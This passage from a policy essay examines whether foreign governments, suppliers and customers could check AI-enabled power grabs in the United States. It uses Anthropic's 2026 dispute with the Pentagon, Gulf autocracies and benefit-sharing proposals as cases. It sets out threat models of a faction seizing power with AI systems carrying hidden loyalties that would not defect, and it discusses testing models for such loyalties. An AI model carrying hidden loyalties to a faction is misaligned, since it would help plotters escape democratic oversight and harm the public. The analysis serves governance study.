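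Foreigners can do the most before anyone attempts to seize power. If British and Japanese agencies have the same models as a faction in Washington, the faction doesn't have sole use of them. Foreign customers also have reason to test a model for hidden loyalties, because a ministry in Tokyo doesn't want software that secretly serves an American politician or executive. Their tests would help Americans too, but only if the American government used the same model.

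Once a coup attempt begins, foreign governments have very little time to respond. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed in three days. Naunihal Singh, who studies military coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers try to join whichever side they expect to win. A quick announcement that allies won't recognise the new government might therefore persuade some officers that the coup will fail. AI systems loyal to the plotters would not change sides in response.

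Foreign hosts could cut the electricity to American-owned data centres, and suppliers could stop shipping chips, but the group would keep the computing power already in the United States. Customers who cancelled their contracts would mainly hurt the developers.

A new regime can survive even when its neighbours withhold something essential. After the army seized power in Niger in July 2023, Nigeria cut off the supply that had met about 70 per cent of Niger's electricity needs, and other neighbours closed their borders and froze its assets. Seven months later the regional bloc lifted most of the sanctions, with the junta still in office. Pressure worked in the Gambia in 2017, when President Yahya Jammeh refused to leave after losing an election. He went into exile after West African troops crossed the border, but no country could threaten the United States with that kind of military intervention.

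A slower takeover would give other countries more time to respond, but there might never be an obvious moment to act. South Korea probably wouldn't stop selling memory chips if an American president replaced some officials with AI or ignored a court ruling. By the time a takeover was clearly under way, the group seizing power might no longer need South Korean chips.

The prospect of foreign pressure could still deter a takeover. A president whose supporters include exporters and technology investors would have to consider what those supporters would lose if American companies were cut off from their foreign suppliers and customers. That prospect is less likely to deter people who think AI is about to give them permanent power.

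### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Davidson argues that data centres in other countries would give AI companies more bargaining power with the US government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows some of what a company needs in order to refuse its government, and how far foreign business helps.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and talks broke down. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its models a "significant supply chain risk". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the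 Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under one of them, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". The judge found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation.

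*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but ruled that its motives didn't matter. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

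On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

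The company has done well anyway. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), it says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still completed its record stock market listing in November. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so losing a $200 million contract could hardly threaten the company.

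Foreign customers provided about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $1.5 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That is more than seven times the value of the Pentagon contract, so this income did make it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon. But American customers paid about twice as much, and the US government can stop foreign revenue more directly than domestic revenue, as it did with the June export order.

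Foreign data centres would have similar weaknesses. Anthropic warned investors that controls on chip exports could limit where it and its partners build, and that its staff could face immigration or visa action.

A foreign government could offer the company a place to relocate. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reported that, after the dispute began, British officials drafted proposals for a larger Anthropic office in London and a second stock market listing there. The US government might treat a company more carefully if it believed the company could leave. But a frontier developer would have to move work that runs on thousands of chips, persuade its staff to emigrate and probably obtain American licences, so Britain can't offer much protection in an urgent dispute.

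### Whether stronger companies are a good thing

When Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance, it limited what a small group in Washington could do with its models. A company with more foreign revenue could afford to refuse more often. It could also resist government orders for selfish reasons, for example by refusing to stop training a dangerous model. Overseas sites would make both kinds of refusal easier.

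Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the balance of power between AI companies and the state is unsettled in the United States. He warns that companies could cut weaker countries off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or online content. If a middle power helps these companies become independent of Washington, it might therefore find them harder to deal with.

In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argues that middle powers are wrong to treat states as the main competitors, because private companies already hold much of the power. She notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. This comparison makes Nvidia look stronger than it is, because market value is what investors would pay for all of the company's future profits, whereas GDP is what Germany produces in one year. Germany also has courts, taxes and an army.

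A host country that wants to restrain both the companies and the US government could ask for guaranteed access and also require the operator to publish its rules for government use and let domestic inspectors test the models. The company would then gain capacity outside the United States but remain under some government oversight.

### Authoritarian participants and national elites

Participation can strengthen autocracies as well as democracies. Egan warns that undemocratic countries with capital, plentiful energy and flexible regulation are trying to build frontier-scale data centres, and that without safeguards they could overtake the United States. She recommends working with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia on terms that keep them behind the United States. A frontier developer in the Gulf would weaken American dominance, but it would answer to rulers who can't be voted out.

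AI could also make the Emirates' rulers safer at home. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and the country relies on foreign workers for much of its labour. If AI and robots did that work, and eventually some of the work of the police and army, the rulers would need the cooperation of fewer people. These rulers would be unreliable opponents of a coup in Washington, because a ruling family that deals personally with an American president may prefer a partner who no longer has to consult Congress.

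Income from AI might also make rulers less dependent on their people, as oil income is thought to do. Michael Ross, a political scientist, has found that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect, so the comparison with oil is a reason for caution but weak grounds for predicting what AI income would do.

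Democratic elites can also keep most of the gains. Foreign investors own about 70 per cent of TSMC, so much of its profit leaves Taiwan, and an ordinary Taiwanese family benefits mainly through jobs, taxes and any shares it owns. A government can spread the gains more widely by taxing them and spending the money well, but participation doesn't ensure that it will.

### Countries with nothing to withhold

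Most poor countries make no advanced chips, have little spare electricity and buy so little AI that losing their business would matter little to any developer. Segal doubts that even middle powers can realistically control their own AI, let alone developing economies.

Countries without frontier models might gain if several countries competed to supply them. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union provided the money instead. But Egypt had the Suez Canal, and a country without anything comparable would have attracted less interest. The superpowers also armed opposing sides in poor countries such as Angola. Several centres of AI power could bring Africa cheaper models or new proxy wars, and poor countries would have little control over which they got.

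International benefit-sharing is meant to help these countries even though they have no leverage. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader benefits. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary future profits.

Suppose a company agreed to give away 20 per cent of any profits above 1 per cent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe 20 per cent of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion. Divided among the poorest billion people, that would be $160 each. The money would make a real difference to a family living on $2 a day, but it would not give their government any control over AI. The company could also stop paying once no court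 or government could make it continue.

The record of benefit-sharing is mixed. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research, such as work on pandemics, but have usually not received the benefits. They also note that poorer countries still lag far behind in space, although the United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind. Sharing AI faces further obstacles, because governments treat it as a matter of national security, private companies control the best models, and many poor countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use them. Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that the United States might share AI mainly to strengthen its own position against China, which would concentrate power further.

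They suggest that India could bargain on behalf of others, since it was already OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. To do so, India would have to give up some advantage for itself, and it hasn't yet shown that it would. More modestly, middle powers could include benefits for poorer countries in their own contracts. For example, a host could ask a developer to reserve 1 per cent of a data centre's capacity for hospitals and universities in countries without such a data centre.

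### Other ways to check concentrated power

Foreign participation competes for political attention with checks that may work better against particular kinds of dominance.

| Check | One dominant state | A small group inside it | A few companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign participation | Useful while inputs are hard to replace | Mostly useful before a takeover | Weak, and may strengthen the companies |
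| Domestic law in the leading state | Weak, because voters may benefit from dominance | Potentially strong, but only while officials obey it | Strong |
| Competition among AI companies | Weak if they are all in one country | Some help, because nobody has sole access | Strong |
| Benefit-sharing | Softens the effects | Almost none | Weak |

American law can act against a small group earlier and more directly than foreign suppliers can. Congress could require the government to buy AI from several developers, publish the rules its systems follow, and use military systems that refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar safeguards. The September ruling works against such safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former security officials told the court that no company can promise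 safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

Competition means that someone plotting to seize power from inside one AI company would face rivals with similar models. But it also makes a company's refusals less effective. A government that dislikes Anthropic's limits can ask OpenAI or Google to do the same work without those limits. Refusals could reliably stop such work only if the companies agreed on their limits or Congress set them.

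Foreign governments can support these American safeguards with little effort. Before renewing a large contract, they can ask the developer whether it sells the same model to the US government, which uses it refuses to allow that government, and who has tested the model for hidden loyalties. Developers could answer these questions without breaking any export rule, and Congress could use the answers too.
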